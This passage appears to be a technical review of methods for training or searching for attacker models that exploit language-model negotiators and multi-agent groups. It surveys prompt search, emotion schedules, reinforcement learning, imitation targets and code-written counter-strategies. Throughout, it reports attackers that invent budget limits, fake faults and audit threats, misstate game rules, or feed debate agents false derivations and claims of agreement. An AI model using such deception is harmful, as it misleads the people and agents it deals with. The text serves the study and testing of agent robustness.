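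A less greedy attack might have earned more. If GPT-5.2 always accepted a demand for 70 of the 100 units, the attacker would earn 40 per episode, slightly more than the 39.1 it got by demanding about 90. GPT-5.2 would then break even instead of losing 20. The published results don't show whether GPT-5.2 would accept such an offer every time, but it accepted much worse ones in most episodes.

### What the attackers said

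The tactics differ between games, mostly because the attacker needs something different from the target in each one. In the auction, it needs the target to bid low. Besides inventing bid limits, some attackers suggested that both sides bid moderately, but then bid more themselves than they had implied.

In the project game, the attacker needs the target to commit most of the money. Some attackers claimed to have a strict budget limit and described their contribution as matching funds. Others invented a technical fault that would make the system record only the first commitment, or a procedure that required the target to commit first.

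When the target was selling, attackers quoted cheaper rival offers, set deadlines and asked directly for the lowest acceptable price. Some cited an official price index and warned that any price outside its range would trigger an audit. In bargaining, they offered a choice of a few splits that all favored the attacker, or presented a lopsided split as the default.

Not every tactic on the list is an exploit. In one group of bargaining messages, the attacker proposes an even split, and in one group from the project game, it looks for contributions that both sides can afford. Wang and colleagues say their categories cover everything the optimized attackers did, including normal negotiation.

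The categories are rough. To make them, the researchers counted the words in each message, reduced the counts to two dimensions and grouped nearby points. A language model then named the groups. The method sorts messages by vocabulary, so two messages that work the same way can end up in different groups if one mentions an auditor and the other a software update. Someone also has to choose the number of groups in advance. The categories are a useful guide to what the search found, but not a reliable count of the targets' distinct weaknesses.

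### Giving the search more than a score

In Wang and colleagues' published pseudocode, the step that writes variants receives only the old prompt, without its score. *Intent-Preserving Adversarial User Simulation for Multi-Turn Agent Evaluation* (2026) uses a similar loop to build difficult simulated users for a fixed agent, but also gives that step the old prompt's score and a record of what happened. It keeps only candidates that pass a validity check. A tester could use such a check to enforce a narrower message contract during the search, instead of discarding illegal attackers at the end.

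Zhang and colleagues provide some evidence of how much a better-informed search can achieve. They used a prompt optimizer called GEPA to improve GPT-5 as a bargainer against their fixed program. Claude Opus 4.6 read records of past negotiations, limited to what the bargainer could see, and revised the strategy section of the prompt. The bargainer's score was mainly its share of the available surplus, but it also got full marks for walking away when no profitable deal existed and a penalty for serious rule violations.

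On 1,800 separate test episodes, the average score rose from 0.674 to 0.776. This closed 38 percent of the gap to a reference player that knows the program's private information. No prompt could have closed the whole gap without that information. GPT-5 had done far better when it knew the program's price limit, which suggests that it could carry out a good strategy but that the search had trouble finding one that worked without knowing the limit.

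The final prompt reads mostly like general negotiating advice, with nothing specific to the program. It tells the agent to open aggressively, concede in shrinking steps and refuse poor deals. The optimized agent made about 7 percentage points fewer deals than before, but earned more on those it made. By contrast, many of the attacks that Wang and colleagues found depend on the target treating whatever it reads as true, and a program that responds by formula can't be exploited this way. Prompt search may therefore find larger gains against language agents than against programs.

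### Evolving a schedule of emotions

*EvoEmo* (Long, Xu and colleagues, 2025) searches over moods instead of instructions. The attacker is a buyer in a price negotiation, and the seller is a language model with no emotional guidance. The buyer has seven moods: anger, disgust, fear, happiness, sadness, surprise and neutral. A 7-by-7 table gives the probability of moving from each mood to each of the others. Before every message, the system draws the next mood from the table and tells the buyer model that it feels that way.

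In the published algorithm, the next mood depends on the current mood but not on the seller's last reply. The schedule therefore can't switch to a friendlier tone because the seller has just softened. Only the language model that writes the messages can make that kind of adjustment.

The search imitates biological evolution. It starts with 20 policies, each with a set of random mood sequences, and scores them in simulated negotiations. Higher-scoring policies are more likely to become parents. The search then splices pairs of sequences together at a random point, changes some moods at random, and updates each policy's table by counting how often one mood follows another. Unlike the search of Wang and colleagues, it also carries the best quarter of the policies over unchanged. The search runs for five generations.

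The score is not simply profit. For a successful negotiation it is proportional to

savings / (1 + log(number of rounds)),

and a breakdown scores zero. With natural logarithms, saving 50 percent in 5 rounds scores 0.19, while saving 60 percent in 10 rounds scores 0.18. The search would therefore prefer the buyer who saves less but finishes sooner. This is sensible for building a practical negotiator, but an attacker meant to measure exploitability should maximize its payoff alone. The effect may be small in this case. When the researchers compared two other ways of counting rounds, savings were 39.4 percent with one and 40.5 percent with the other.

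The test used 20 scenarios from a collection of secondhand sales and rentals, with GPT-5-mini, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3.1 each playing both roles. Running each scenario five times for each of the nine pairings and three kinds of buyer gave 2,700 negotiations. In every pairing, the evolved buyer saved more than a buyer without emotional prompts or one with a single fixed emotion. In a separate analysis, savings rose from 11.4 percent after one iteration to 35.4 percent after three and 41.7 percent after five. Five more iterations brought no improvement.

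Different sellers responded to different fixed emotions. GPT-5-mini conceded to anger and disgust but not to sadness or fear, while DeepSeek-V3.1 was more susceptible to sadness and fear. Gemini 2.5 Pro hardly responded to any fixed negative emotion, yet it conceded more to the evolved buyer. A tester who used only an angry persona would have ranked these sellers quite differently from one who used only a sad persona.

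The 41.7 percent should not be read as a measure of exploitability, for several reasons. The prompts encouraged both sides to be flexible and reach agreement, so the sellers may have been easier to move than ordinary ones. A third model also checked that the final price covered the seller's cost, so sellers could bargain badly but couldn't show the kind of avoidable loss that Wang and colleagues found. Finally, the researchers describe only one set of 20 scenarios, and a schedule may suit particular products and prices. If the aim is to exploit these particular sellers, it is right to test against them again, but the scenarios should be new.

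The experiment also lacks a buyer whose moods change at random throughout, so it is hard to tell how much of the benefit comes from a good schedule and how much from variety. The first iteration is a partial substitute, because the search starts with random sequences, and these saved little.

Later work by the same lead author gives reason for caution about emotional schedules in general. Long, Liu and Xu tested a more elaborate system that chooses emotions during a debt negotiation. With GPT-4o-mini as the negotiator, the outcome score was 14.5 without emotional guidance and 14.8 with the best version of the system, and both 95 percent intervals ran from about 10 to more than 20. Any benefit was too small to detect, but this is not a failed replication of *EvoEmo*, because the study used a different game and method.

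*EmoDistill* (Long, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) suggests that a good schedule of emotions may not be enough if the model expresses them badly. *EvoEmo* optimizes which emotion the buyer shows but leaves the wording to an unchanged model, which may express well-chosen anger as vague politeness or follow it with an early concession. Similarly, in a prompt search, the attacker model may carry out a good instruction badly. To correct this, a tester has to change the model itself.

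## How is an attacker model trained by reinforcement learning?

Reinforcement learning adjusts the attacker model's weights (the numbers that determine its output), which prompt search leaves unchanged. The attacker plays many episodes against a target whose own weights stay fixed. After each batch, a training program makes the attacker more likely to repeat the choices it made in better-than-average episodes. Nobody has to suggest tactics or supply examples of good play.

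The tester needs the attacker's weights but not the target's. The target only has to reply, so it can be a closed model that the tester reaches through a company's servers.

### The training loop

A typical run goes as follows:

1. Start with an ordinary language model as the attacker. Its prompt gives the rules, its role and its private information.
2. Draw a batch of starting situations, such as different products to haggle over or different hands of cards.
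3. Play several complete episodes against the target from each starting situation. These episodes differ because both models choose their words partly at random.
4. Record the attacker's payoff in each episode.
5. Compare each payoff with the payoffs of the other episodes from the same starting situation. The difference is the episode's advantage.
6. Adjust the weights slightly, so that the attacker's choices become more likely if the advantage was positive and less likely if it was negative.
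7. Return to step 2 with the new weights.

In step 6, the program moves the weights in the direction

sum over the attacker's turns of A × ∇ log π(message | situation).

Here A is the advantage, π is the probability the attacker assigned to the message it sent, and ∇ is the direction of change in the attacker's weights that raises log π fastest. Log π is the sum of the log probabilities of the message's tokens, and each token is weighted by the same A. The sum leaves out the target's tokens because the attacker didn't choose them.

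This way of giving credit is crude. If an attacker makes a clever offer, adds a pointless remark and earns a lot, the update makes both more likely. But the remark will appear about as often in bad episodes, so over many episodes the increases and decreases in its likelihood roughly cancel.

Many runs also penalize the attacker for drifting too far from the original model. The penalty helps keep the messages readable, but it discourages strange messages that work.

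### The group-relative advantage

Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*, calculate the advantage by leaving one episode out of the average. For episode *k* in a group of K episodes,

A_k = G_k − (sum of G over the other episodes) / (K − 1).

G is the return, the attacker's total payoff with later payoffs usually counted slightly less. In a game that pays out every round, G includes only payoffs from the current turn onward, since a message can't affect what the attacker has already earned.

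Suppose an attacker negotiates over the same product four times and earns 0.8, 0.5, 0.5 and 0:

| Return | Mean of the other three | Advantage |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.33 | +0.47 |
| 0.5 | 0.43 | +0.07 |
| 0.5 | 0.43 | +0.07 |
| 0 | 0.60 | −0.60 |

The update mostly discourages whatever caused the breakdown and encourages whatever earned 0.8. Subtracting the average doesn't bias the update, because the other episodes' returns don't depend on what the attacker said in this episode.

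The advantages in a group always add up to zero, so if every episode earns the same reward, every advantage is zero and the attacker learns nothing from that group. For example, if the rock-paper-scissors target always plays rock after one particular sentence, an attacker that never happens to say that sentence never gets the reward that would reinforce saying it.

### Trust-and-Split

Piche and colleagues designed a game called Trust-and-Split, in which two players divide ten coins in each of ten rounds. At the start of a round, each player privately receives a hand: rock, paper or scissors. The player with the winning hand values each coin at 10 points, and the other player values each coin at 1. Each player sends one message, and then both propose at the same time how many coins to keep. A player receives

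10 × own proposal / max(10, sum of both proposals).

If the proposals add up to ten or less, both players get what they asked for. Otherwise, they share the coins in proportion to their proposals. Both players see the hands and proposals before the next round.

If the players are honest and always give all ten coins to the player with the winning hand, that player gets 100 points and the other gets nothing. Each player wins half the time, so each averages 50 points per round. If both always ask for ten coins, they get five each, worth 50 points to one and 5 to the other, for an average of 27.5. A player can guarantee an average of 27.5 by always asking for ten.

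An attacker can earn at most 55 points, by taking all ten coins in every round. This is only 5 more than it would earn from honest cooperation, but the target would earn nothing, compared with 50 from cooperation and the 27.5 it could have guaranteed itself. Most of the damage comes from rounds in which the attacker has the losing hand. If both players ask for ten coins in such a round, the attacker gets 5 points and the target gets 50. If the attacker instead convinces the target to ask for none, the attacker gets 10 and the target gets 0. Because the attacker gains only 5 points when the target loses 50, the target's loss is much more informative than the attacker's gain in this game.

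### Why the episodes in a group share a random seed

A random seed is a number that fixes a program's chance events, such as which hands it deals. Piche and colleagues use the same seed for all the episodes in a group, so the attacker gets the same sequence of hands in each one.

An example with four single rounds of Trust-and-Split shows why this helps. The attacker has the winning hand in two rounds and the losing hand in the other two. With each hand, it gets all ten coins in one round and five in the other.

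| Hand | Coins | Return | Advantage if all four form one group | Advantage within the same hand |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Winning | 10 | 100 | +78.3 | +50 |
| Winning | 5 | 50 | +11.7 | −50 |
| Losing | 10 | 10 | −41.7 | +5 |
| Losing | 5 | 5 | −48.3 | −5 |

When all four rounds form one group, the update encourages mediocre play with a winning hand and discourages excellent play with a losing one. These errors would average out over enough episodes because the attacker doesn't choose its hand, but comparing only rounds with the same hand gets all four signs right immediately. It also makes the 5 points from a successful lie easier to detect, since they would otherwise be obscured by differences of 50 or more.

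Piche and colleagues tested this by removing the seed-by-seed comparison from a related training method. The average reward in Trust-and-Split fell from 41.3 to 27.0, and learning stalled near the original model's level. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, which has no chance events, removing the comparison made no difference.

Sharing a seed doesn't remove all the noise, because the models still sample their words at random and the conversations diverge after the first message. Restarting several times from every point in every conversation would give a fairer comparison, but the number of episodes would quickly become impractical.

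### The attack on GPT-OSS-120B

Piche and colleagues then trained Qwen-2.5-7B, a small open model, to maximize its own reward in Trust-and-Split against a frozen GPT-OSS-120B. The attacker did poorly at first. After roughly 50 training steps it began to exploit the target, and the gap between their rewards kept widening. These results are averages over three training runs with different random seeds.

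The attacker sometimes misstated which hand was stronger. For example, when both players knew that the target had rock and the attacker had scissors, the attacker would say that scissors beat rock. It would then argue that it valued the coins more and that the target should ask for fewer, and the target accepted this. Saying that scissors beat rock is a false claim about the rules, not a bluff about private information, so only the two widest of the four message contracts described earlier would allow it. The researchers don't report how much of the attacker's profit depended on such claims.

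GPT-OSS-120B was running at its low reasoning setting. In the published example, its reasoning covered arithmetic but not the possibility that its opponent was deceiving it. It might have detected the trick at a higher setting, but the researchers report no such run. GPT-OSS-120B also did worst of the six targets in the prompt search by Wang and colleagues, so the weakness isn't specific to this game.

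When Piche and colleagues instead trained models by playing them against themselves, the models told the truth about their hands and then asked for all the coins. Lying is pointless against an opponent that asks for ten coins whatever it hears. The attacker probably learned to deceive because GPT-OSS-120B could be persuaded, which is a good reason to train an attacker against its target instead of reusing one trained against another model.

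The researchers also attacked GPT-5 nano, a small closed model from OpenAI, again at low reasoning effort. The attacker began to exploit it after about 150 steps and also misstated which hand was stronger. This took three times as many steps as the attack on GPT-OSS-120B, but cost and query rate limits restricted the researchers to one run, which isn't enough to show whether GPT-5 nano is harder to exploit. The method failed against agents that the same researchers had trained to reciprocate.

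### Learning to haggle

Liu, Chen and colleagues showed in more detail how an attacker's strategy develops. They trained a buyer against a fixed seller, with both starting as Qwen3-30B, a 30-billion-parameter model. They used 802 products for training and held out 128 for testing. In each training iteration, the buyer negotiated over 64 products, eight times each, with at most six rounds per negotiation.

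When the two sides agree, the buyer's reward is

R = (budget − price) / |budget − cost|.

If the budget exceeds the seller's cost, the reward is the fraction of the difference that the buyer keeps. Buying at cost earns 1, and paying the whole budget or walking away earns 0. For some products the budget is below the cost, so any deal has a negative reward and the buyer should leave.

On the held-out products, the average reward rose from 0.013 to 0.766. The buyer reached a deal in 92 percent of negotiations, up from 73 percent, and its share of the bargaining room on completed deals rose from 24 to 84 percent. Roughly 0.1 of the increase in average reward came from the buyer learning to stay within its own budget, rather than from exploiting the seller. Before training, it broke its budget in about a tenth of episodes and received a penalty of 1 each time.

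The improvement came in four phases:

- **Iterations 0 to 12.** The untrained buyer opened close to its budget. It quickly learned to open much lower, and its reward rose.
- **Iterations 12 to 20.** The opening offers became so low that the seller kept refusing. The share of negotiations that ended in a deal fell to its lowest level in the run. The reward stalled, because breakdowns offset a few very good deals.
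- **Iterations 20 to 30.** The buyer raised its opening offers slightly, and deals recovered.
- **Iterations 30 to 60.** The opening offers fell again, but this time the buyer still reached a deal about 90 percent of the time.

The group-relative advantage helps explain how the buyer got out of the deadlock. Suppose seven of the eight negotiations over a product break down and the eighth, with a milder offer, earns 0.5. The formula above gives the successful negotiation an advantage of 0.5 and each of the others about −0.07, so the milder offer becomes more likely. If all eight had broken down, the buyer would have learned nothing from that product.

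A tester who stopped at iteration 20 because the reward had levelled off would have badly underestimated how exploitable the seller was. A plateau is therefore weak evidence that an attacker has found a best response.

Liu, Chen and colleagues attribute the fourth phase to increasingly persuasive language, but the buyer may instead have learned a better sequence of prices. In the $30 purchase described earlier, the buyer first offered $10 and $25 for an item that cost the seller $23.24. Before accepting $30, the seller noted in its private reasoning that the price left a reasonable profit and that the buyer had said it could go no higher. Both the price and the claim seem to have mattered. Replaying the buyer's offers with neutral messages would help separate the two effects, but the researchers don't report such a test.

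### Does the attack work on other sellers?

The trained buyer also did well against a seller it had not trained against, GPT-5.4 with high reasoning effort. Its average reward was 0.408, compared with −0.274 for the untrained buyer. But the 0.408 may be too high. Liu, Chen and colleagues give the same figure for the buyer's share of the bargaining room on completed deals, and only 75 percent of negotiations ended in a deal. Since a negotiation without a deal earns nothing, the average reward should be at most about 0.31 if the share is right.

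Either way, the figure is weak evidence of how exploitable GPT-5.4 is, because the buyer learned to beat a different model. A buyer trained against GPT-5.4 might earn considerably more.

Changing the original seller's prompt affected the buyer's reward even more than changing the model. When the researchers added a short paragraph telling the seller to be stubborn and refuse almost every offer, the reward fell from 0.766 to 0.117. The reward was 0.695 with a begging seller and 0.499 with an insulting one. But only 40 percent of the stubborn seller's negotiations ended in a deal. A buyer trained against this seller might also learn which offers the seller will accept, so the low score doesn't show that stubbornness is a good defense.

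### How much depends on the training settings?

An attacker can fail because the target is strong or because the training went badly. In *Do Small Language Models Learn to Negotiate?*, Tabacof and Joglekar (2026) show how easily training can go badly. They trained Gemma 4 models of four sizes as sellers, in negotiations over contracts with seven to ten terms. The sellers practised against two frozen buyers, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.4-mini. They were then tested against two other buyers, Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6-Terra, and scored on a scale from −0.3 to 1.

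The learning rate, which sets how far each update moves the weights, had a large effect on the smaller models. At a rate of 10⁻⁶, the smallest model improved by 0.001 in 104 steps, which is not a detectable gain. At three times that rate, it improved by about 0.037 in 56 steps. The next size up improved by 0.023 at the lower rate and 0.089 at the higher one. A tester who tried only the lower rate with the smallest model could easily have concluded there was nothing to exploit. Tabacof and Joglekar trained only one model for each combination of size and rate, so some of these differences may be luck.

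Raising the rate further, to ten times the original, increased the smallest model's average score by 0.050, but most of the gain came against GPT-5.6-Terra, which belongs to the same family as the training buyers. The model also leaked fragments of its machine-readable moves into 92 percent of its messages. Gains that depend on the opponent are a concern for a company that wants a good general negotiator, but they suit an attacker as long as the opponent it practises against is its target.

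The larger models also learned to make bold openings, much as the haggling buyer did. Before training, sellers named a contract term in their first message in at most 26 percent of episodes. After training at the tripled rate, the two largest models did so in 77 percent and almost 100 percent of episodes, and they typically proposed about two thirds or more of the contract at once. They then gave up some of what they had asked for. Tabacof and Joglekar chose this comparison after seeing the results, and they can't tell whether the openings caused the higher scores.

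A reward that differs from the game's payoffs can also steer training toward a worse strategy, just as *EvoEmo*'s bias toward quick deals could steer its search. Tabacof and Joglekar give a seller −0.3 when there is no deal, which is sensible for a business that wants to sell. But suppose a tester used the same penalty in a game where the payoff without a deal is 0. A demand that is worth 0.8 if accepted, and is accepted 70 percent of the time, has an expected payoff of 0.56, which beats a safe offer worth 0.5. With the penalty, the demand's expected reward falls to 0.47, so training would favor the safe offer.

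### Small networks that choose only moves

These runs are expensive largely because language models write every message. An attacker that chooses only structured moves, such as bids or prices, can be far smaller. Dewey and colleagues trained a deep Q-network against Solly. It estimates the eventual payoff of each legal move and picks the move with the highest estimate. During training it also tries random moves so that it doesn't settle on a strategy too early.

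This network had three layers of just 64 units each and trained for a million moves. The researchers trained a separate network for each seat. A network with layers four times as wide did no better, so size probably wasn't what limited performance, although a different training method might still have done better. Liar's Poker involves no conversation, so an attacker that can't talk is at no disadvantage.

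Training only the attacker's choice of move can give up a lot in games with conversation. Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Insider Attacks in Multi-Agent LLM Consensus Systems*, tested such an attacker in a game where three GPT-4o agents start at random positions on a line from 0 to 20 and try to meet at the same point within ten rounds. The attacker joins as a fourth member and tries to keep them apart. In each round, everyone sends a short message and picks a new position. A deep Q-network picked the attacker's position, and a program inserted it into a fixed message.

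The agents met in 95 percent of episodes without an attacker, 86 percent with a language model prompted to disrupt them, and 83 percent with the trained network. Each figure comes from 500 episodes. If the episodes are independent, the standard error of the 3-point difference between the attackers is about 2.3 points, so the trained network may not have been better than the prompted model.

*Persuasion from Within*, a later study by Ju, Sun and colleagues (2026), compared several attackers in the same game with Qwen3.5-9B as the target model. In one attacker, a small network chose the position and a language model then wrote a message to support it. In another, a language model learned to choose both the message and the position.

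| Attacker | Episodes in which the agents met |
|---|---|
| None | 45.8% |
| Prompted language model | 32.4% |
| Fixed rule: move to the far end of the line | 24.4% |
| Small network that chooses positions | 23.2% |
| Language model trained on messages and positions | 14.0% |

The small network did hardly better than a simple handwritten rule. Part of the language model's advantage probably comes from learning which words work with which moves, though it is also much larger. A small network that chooses only prices could not make the false claims about rules that worked well in bargaining and auctions.

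### Training against an imitation of the target

The tester can also save money by training the attacker against a cheaper model that imitates the target. The tester collects transcripts of the target, trains a smaller model to predict its replies, and lets the attacker practise on that model. The tester then scores the attacker against the real target. However poor the imitation, the attacker's true expected payoff against the real target is a lower bound on V\*, as it is for any attacker.

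Sun and colleagues imitated the agents with a small network, trained on 1,000 recorded episodes, that predicted each agent's next position but didn't generate messages. Its predictions were exactly right between 53 and 62 percent of the time, depending on the agent's personality. Ju and colleagues instead trained a 4-billion-parameter language model to imitate the messages and decisions of the larger target.

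The most thorough test of this imitation used a debate game in which three agents and an attacker discuss a multiple-choice question for three rounds. The attacker tries to make the others settle on a particular wrong answer. After the first round, the imitation gave the same answer as the real agent 82.7 percent of the time. The real agent, asked again in the same situation, repeated its own answer only 84.7 percent of the time, so the imitation was close to the best possible score.

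Imitations that predicted answers without writing messages did much worse. A network given only the agents' previous answers was right 71.3 percent of the time, less often than a rule that predicts the previous round's majority answer. The difference was largest when an agent changed its answer, which is what an attacker most needs to predict. The full imitation was right in 65.5 percent of these cases, compared with 46.1 percent for a version of the network given the probability each agent assigned to each option instead of its answers. An attacker trained against an imitation that ignores wording can't learn which words are persuasive.

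Without an attacker, the agents answered 68.9 percent of questions correctly. The table shows how this fell as Ju and colleagues improved the attacker:

| Stage of the attack | Agents' accuracy |
|---|---|
| Untrained attacker | 61.0% |
| Preliminary training on messages that the imitation ranked | 57.1% |
| Reinforcement learning against the imitation | 45.4% |
| Further training on situations from live debates | 31.9% |
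| Choosing the best of eight messages at each turn | 25.4% |

In the last stage, the attacker uses the imitation during the debate. It drafts eight messages, predicts the effect of each and sends the most promising one. The trained attackers learned to present false derivations, assert the wrong answer with confidence and claim that the group had already agreed on it.

A rival attacker trained directly on live conversations, using about 52,000 episodes, reduced accuracy only to 42.8 percent. The new method needs about 3,000 recorded and 3,000 live debates. This comparison gives the new method an advantage, because the rival used a smaller model and had trained on a different set of questions. The two attackers did about equally well on the kind of questions the rival had trained on.

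An imitation can also give a misleading estimate of how much damage an attack does. In the game about meeting on a line, the imitation agents met in 31.5 percent of episodes without an attacker and 15.0 percent with the trained one. The real agents met in 45.8 and 14.0 percent. The imitation's meeting rate was close to the real one under attack but too low without an attacker, so a tester who relied on it would have estimated that the attack reduced meetings by 16.5 percentage points instead of 31.8.

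The more serious drawback is that an imitation learns only from its transcripts. If nobody in them says the sentence that makes the rock-paper-scissors target play rock, the imitation can't learn that reaction, and an attacker that practises on it can't discover the weakness. Ju and colleagues reduced this problem by including episodes with a prompted malicious agent, which show how the targets respond to some kinds of manipulation. But a tactic that no one has tried on the real target may work quite differently on the imitation.

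## How can a language model write the exploit strategy itself?

Reinforcement learning can reinforce a tactic only after the attacker has happened to try it. A language model can sometimes skip much of this trial and error by working out the target's weakness first. *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (2025) gives an example from a game in which two programs compete for coins on a grid. Between rounds, a language model reads the opponent's latest program and rewrites its own. In one match, the model identified that the opponent always headed for the red coin, except when it moved to defend its own coin from imminent capture. The model concluded that the opponent's next square was predictable and wrote a program to exploit this.

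A language model can study the game's rules, the target's transcripts, or the target's code, identify a weakness, and write an explicit plan or program to exploit it. A program can then play any number of episodes without calling the model again. Prompt search also uses a language model to propose attacks, but the profit-driven search described earlier produces only instructions, which another model has to interpret in every conversation. The two approaches overlap. The optimizer that Zhang and colleagues used on GPT-5 read records of past negotiations but produced a prompt, and some researchers search over programs much as others search over prompts.

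### One new counter-strategy per round

Hennes, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Code-Space Response Oracles*, built a general version of this idea for two-player zero-sum games. Their aim was to approximate an equilibrium, not to exploit one opponent. The method keeps a growing set of programs and repeats these steps:

1. Play the programs in the set against each other and record the average payoffs.
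2. Compute an equilibrium of this small game, which gives each program a probability.
3. Ask a language model to write a program that does as well as possible against that mixture.
4. Test the new program and, in some versions, have the model revise it.
5. Add the program to the set and return to step 1.

The prompt in step 3 contains the rules in plain language, the exact inputs and outputs that a playable program needs, and either the opponents' source code or a language model's summary of how they play. Because the code of many programs soon becomes too long, the prompt may include only the five programs with the highest probabilities.

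Hennes and colleagues compare three modes. In the simplest, the model gets one attempt at writing the program. In the second, if the program loses on average, the model gets it back with its score and tries again, up to ten times. The third uses AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system in which a language model edits many programs in parallel and high-scoring programs are more likely to be chosen for further edits.

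A tester with a frozen target needs only steps 3 and 4, with the target in place of the mixture. The second mode stops as soon as the new program breaks even, so it would need a different stopping rule for an attacker, which should score as high as possible. The tester should also check the code for cheating. *Modular Discovery of General Game-Playing Algorithms with Large Language Models* includes an automatic check that model-written code doesn't look at an opponent's hidden information.

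The method extends LLM-PSRO, which Bachrach, Toledo and colleagues presented in *Combining Code Generating Large Language Models and Self-Play to Iteratively Refine Strategies* (2025). LLM-PSRO uses nearly the same loop, but the model writes several independent candidates each round and is never given their scores. The candidate with the best record over 1,000 games joins the set.

Bachrach and colleagues tested LLM-PSRO on checkers with CodeLlama-7B, a small model by current standards. Each of 20 runs started with three programs and added five more. If the new programs had been no better than the old ones, the original three would have had about 3/8 of the equilibrium probability. They had only about a quarter, so the later programs were stronger. But the researchers didn't test any of the programs against outside opponents, so they may all have been weak.

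### Rock-paper-scissors over 1,000 throws

Hennes and colleagues did use outside opponents. Their first game was rock-paper-scissors repeated for 1,000 throws, which gives a program time to learn its opponent's habits. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote the programs over 20 rounds. The researchers then tested the final mixture against 43 bots that people had written by hand, which had played no part in the loop. The table gives wins minus losses per match:

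| How the programs came about | Average over the 43 bots | Loss to the worst bot |
|---|---|---|
| One attempt, no information about opponents | 135.3 | 614.2 |
| One attempt, with summaries of opponents | 130.2 | 66.7 |
| Refinement, with the code of five opponents | 159.8 | 37.7 |
| Evolutionary search, with summaries | 50.5 | 25.2 |
| Reinforcement learning instead of a language model | −108.9 | 423.2 |

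Even without information about its opponents, the model wrote programs that did well on average, but one bot beat them by more than 600 throws. Giving it that information reduced this loss to 67. Evolutionary search had the smallest worst-case loss (25.2 ± 20.3), but the results varied so much between runs that its lead over refinement (37.7 ± 10.6) may be luck.

Evolutionary search also had the lowest average of the four language-model methods. Hennes and colleagues explain that weak programs drop out of the equilibrium mixture, so a better search spends its effort on withstanding strong opponents and learns less about profiting from weak ones. This problem should disappear if the only opponent is the target. (Prompted language agents that chose every move themselves had higher averages, but they needed a model call for every throw.)

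The last column of the table shows the worst loss within a fixed pool of bots, so true exploitability could be much higher.

The reinforcement-learning rival used the same loop, but trained a neural network in step 3. The network lost by 109 throws, whereas a player who chooses at random breaks even with every bot on average, which suggests that the training failed. Hennes and colleagues tried several learning rates and network sizes. But they also quote an earlier result for a different learning method, a contextual regret minimizer, which averaged 164.8 and lost to its worst bot by only 16.3. The comparison is therefore stronger evidence against this network than against learning from play in general.

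The program with the highest average, 238.3, would have ranked between second and third among the bots. It runs 32 simple predictors at once. Some look for patterns in the opponent's last few moves, some look for cycles, and some assume that the opponent is trying to predict the program. Each predictor's score shrinks by 1.5 percent every throw and rises by 1 when the predictor is right. The predictors then vote on the opponent's next move, with weights equal to the fifth power of their scores.

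The fifth power makes the program quickly favor its most accurate predictor. In the long run, a predictor that is always right has three times the score of one that is right a third of the time, so its vote counts 3^5 = 243 times as much. It can therefore outvote the other 31 predictors even if they all agree on a different move.

Some of this design may come from Gemini's training data. Hennes and colleagues acknowledge that the data probably covers strategies for such a well-known game, which could make the results better than they would be in a new game.

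### Leduc poker over 100 hands

The second game was Leduc poker, the small poker game described earlier, repeated for 100 hands. The test opponents were a near-equilibrium player, a player who always calls, and a player who folds whenever possible. The table shows average winnings per match over three runs:

| How the programs came about | Against near-equilibrium play | Against always calling | Against always folding |
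|---|---|---|---|
| One attempt | −19.6 | 99.7 | 41.0 |
| Refinement | −9.8 | 83.8 | 57.3 |
| Evolutionary search | −4.4 | 110.3 | 42.0 |
| Reinforcement learning instead of a language model | −58.4 | 57.7 | 40.7 |
| Near-equilibrium player | 0.0 | 62.1 | 57.4 |

Evolutionary search nearly broke even against the near-equilibrium player, and it won far more from the opponent who always calls than the near-equilibrium player did. The reinforcement-learning network again came last against all three opponents, though only by a very small margin in the last column.

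Every method did poorly in that column. A player who raises every hand against an opponent who always folds would win at least one chip per hand, or at least 100 per match, but no method averaged even 60. The programs had faced only each other in the loop that produced them, and nobody asked the model to beat this opponent. So the averages don't show how well Gemini can write a counter-strategy for a known target, which is what a tester would want to know.

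The best single poker program shows how such a counter-strategy can work. It counts how often the opponent has folded in each situation and uses the estimated chance of a fold, *f*, to value a raise:

value of raising = *f* × pot + (1 − *f*) × (chance of winning × final pot − cost of raising).

Suppose the pot is 4, a raise costs 4, and the program has a 20 percent chance of winning if the opponent calls. A call would make the final pot 12, so a raise is worth 4*f* − 1.6(1 − *f*), where *f* is the estimated chance that the opponent folds. Checking is worth 0.2 × 4 = 0.8, so the program bluffs if *f* is above about 43 percent. It starts by assuming that *f* is 33 percent, but a single fold in the same situation raises the estimate to 50 percent, which is enough for it to start bluffing. Against an opponent who always calls, *f* falls towards zero and the program stops bluffing.

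Hennes and colleagues consider this kind of readability a major advantage over neural networks. A tester can read the attacker's code to see which weakness it exploits. However, the comments a model writes about its code aren't always reliable. This program's opening comment describes a "bravery" parameter that adapts to the opponent's passivity and aggression, but the code contains no such parameter.

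### From transcripts to a counter-strategy

The main limit of these results is that the model could read its opponents' source code or a summary of it. A language agent has no such code. Its prompt may describe a strategy, but the agent may not follow it, and nobody can work out the rest of its behaviour by inspecting billions of weights. For example, a reader could not have learned from Foster's prompts for matching pennies that Gemma 4 always picks the first-listed action. A tester has to infer such habits from what the agent says and does.

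A constructed example shows how this might work. Suppose a seller has a cost of 40 and opens at 100. After each offer, it concedes half the gap between its price and the offer, but never goes below its cost:

next price = max(40, (price + offer) / 2).

The tester doesn't know this rule but has two transcripts:

| Transcript | Seller's price | Buyer's offer | Seller's next price | Share of the gap conceded |
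|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 100 | 50 | 75 | 50% |
| First | 75 | 55 | 65 | 50% |
| Second | 100 | 20 | 60 | 50% |
| Second | 60 | 30 | 45 | 50% |
| Second | 45 | 32 | 40 | 38% |

Conceding half the gap fits every row except the last. Cutting the price by a quarter each time also fits the first row, but the seller would then have asked for 56.25 next, not 65. In the last row, conceding half the gap would give 38.5, but the seller stopped at 40, which suggests that it has a minimum price. Someone who read only the first transcript would have learned how the seller concedes but not its minimum price.

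The weakness is that the buyer's offers control the seller's price, and a very low offer costs the buyer nothing. If the buyer keeps repeating an offer *b*, the price after *n* offers is

*b* + (100 − *b*) / 2^*n*,

until it reaches the minimum. A program can therefore offer 10 twice. The seller asks for 55 and then, because the formula gives only 32.5, for 40. The program accepts. If the item is worth 80 to the buyer, this earns 40, the most that anyone could get from a seller that never sells below cost. A buyer who accepted the 65 at the end of the first transcript would have earned 15.

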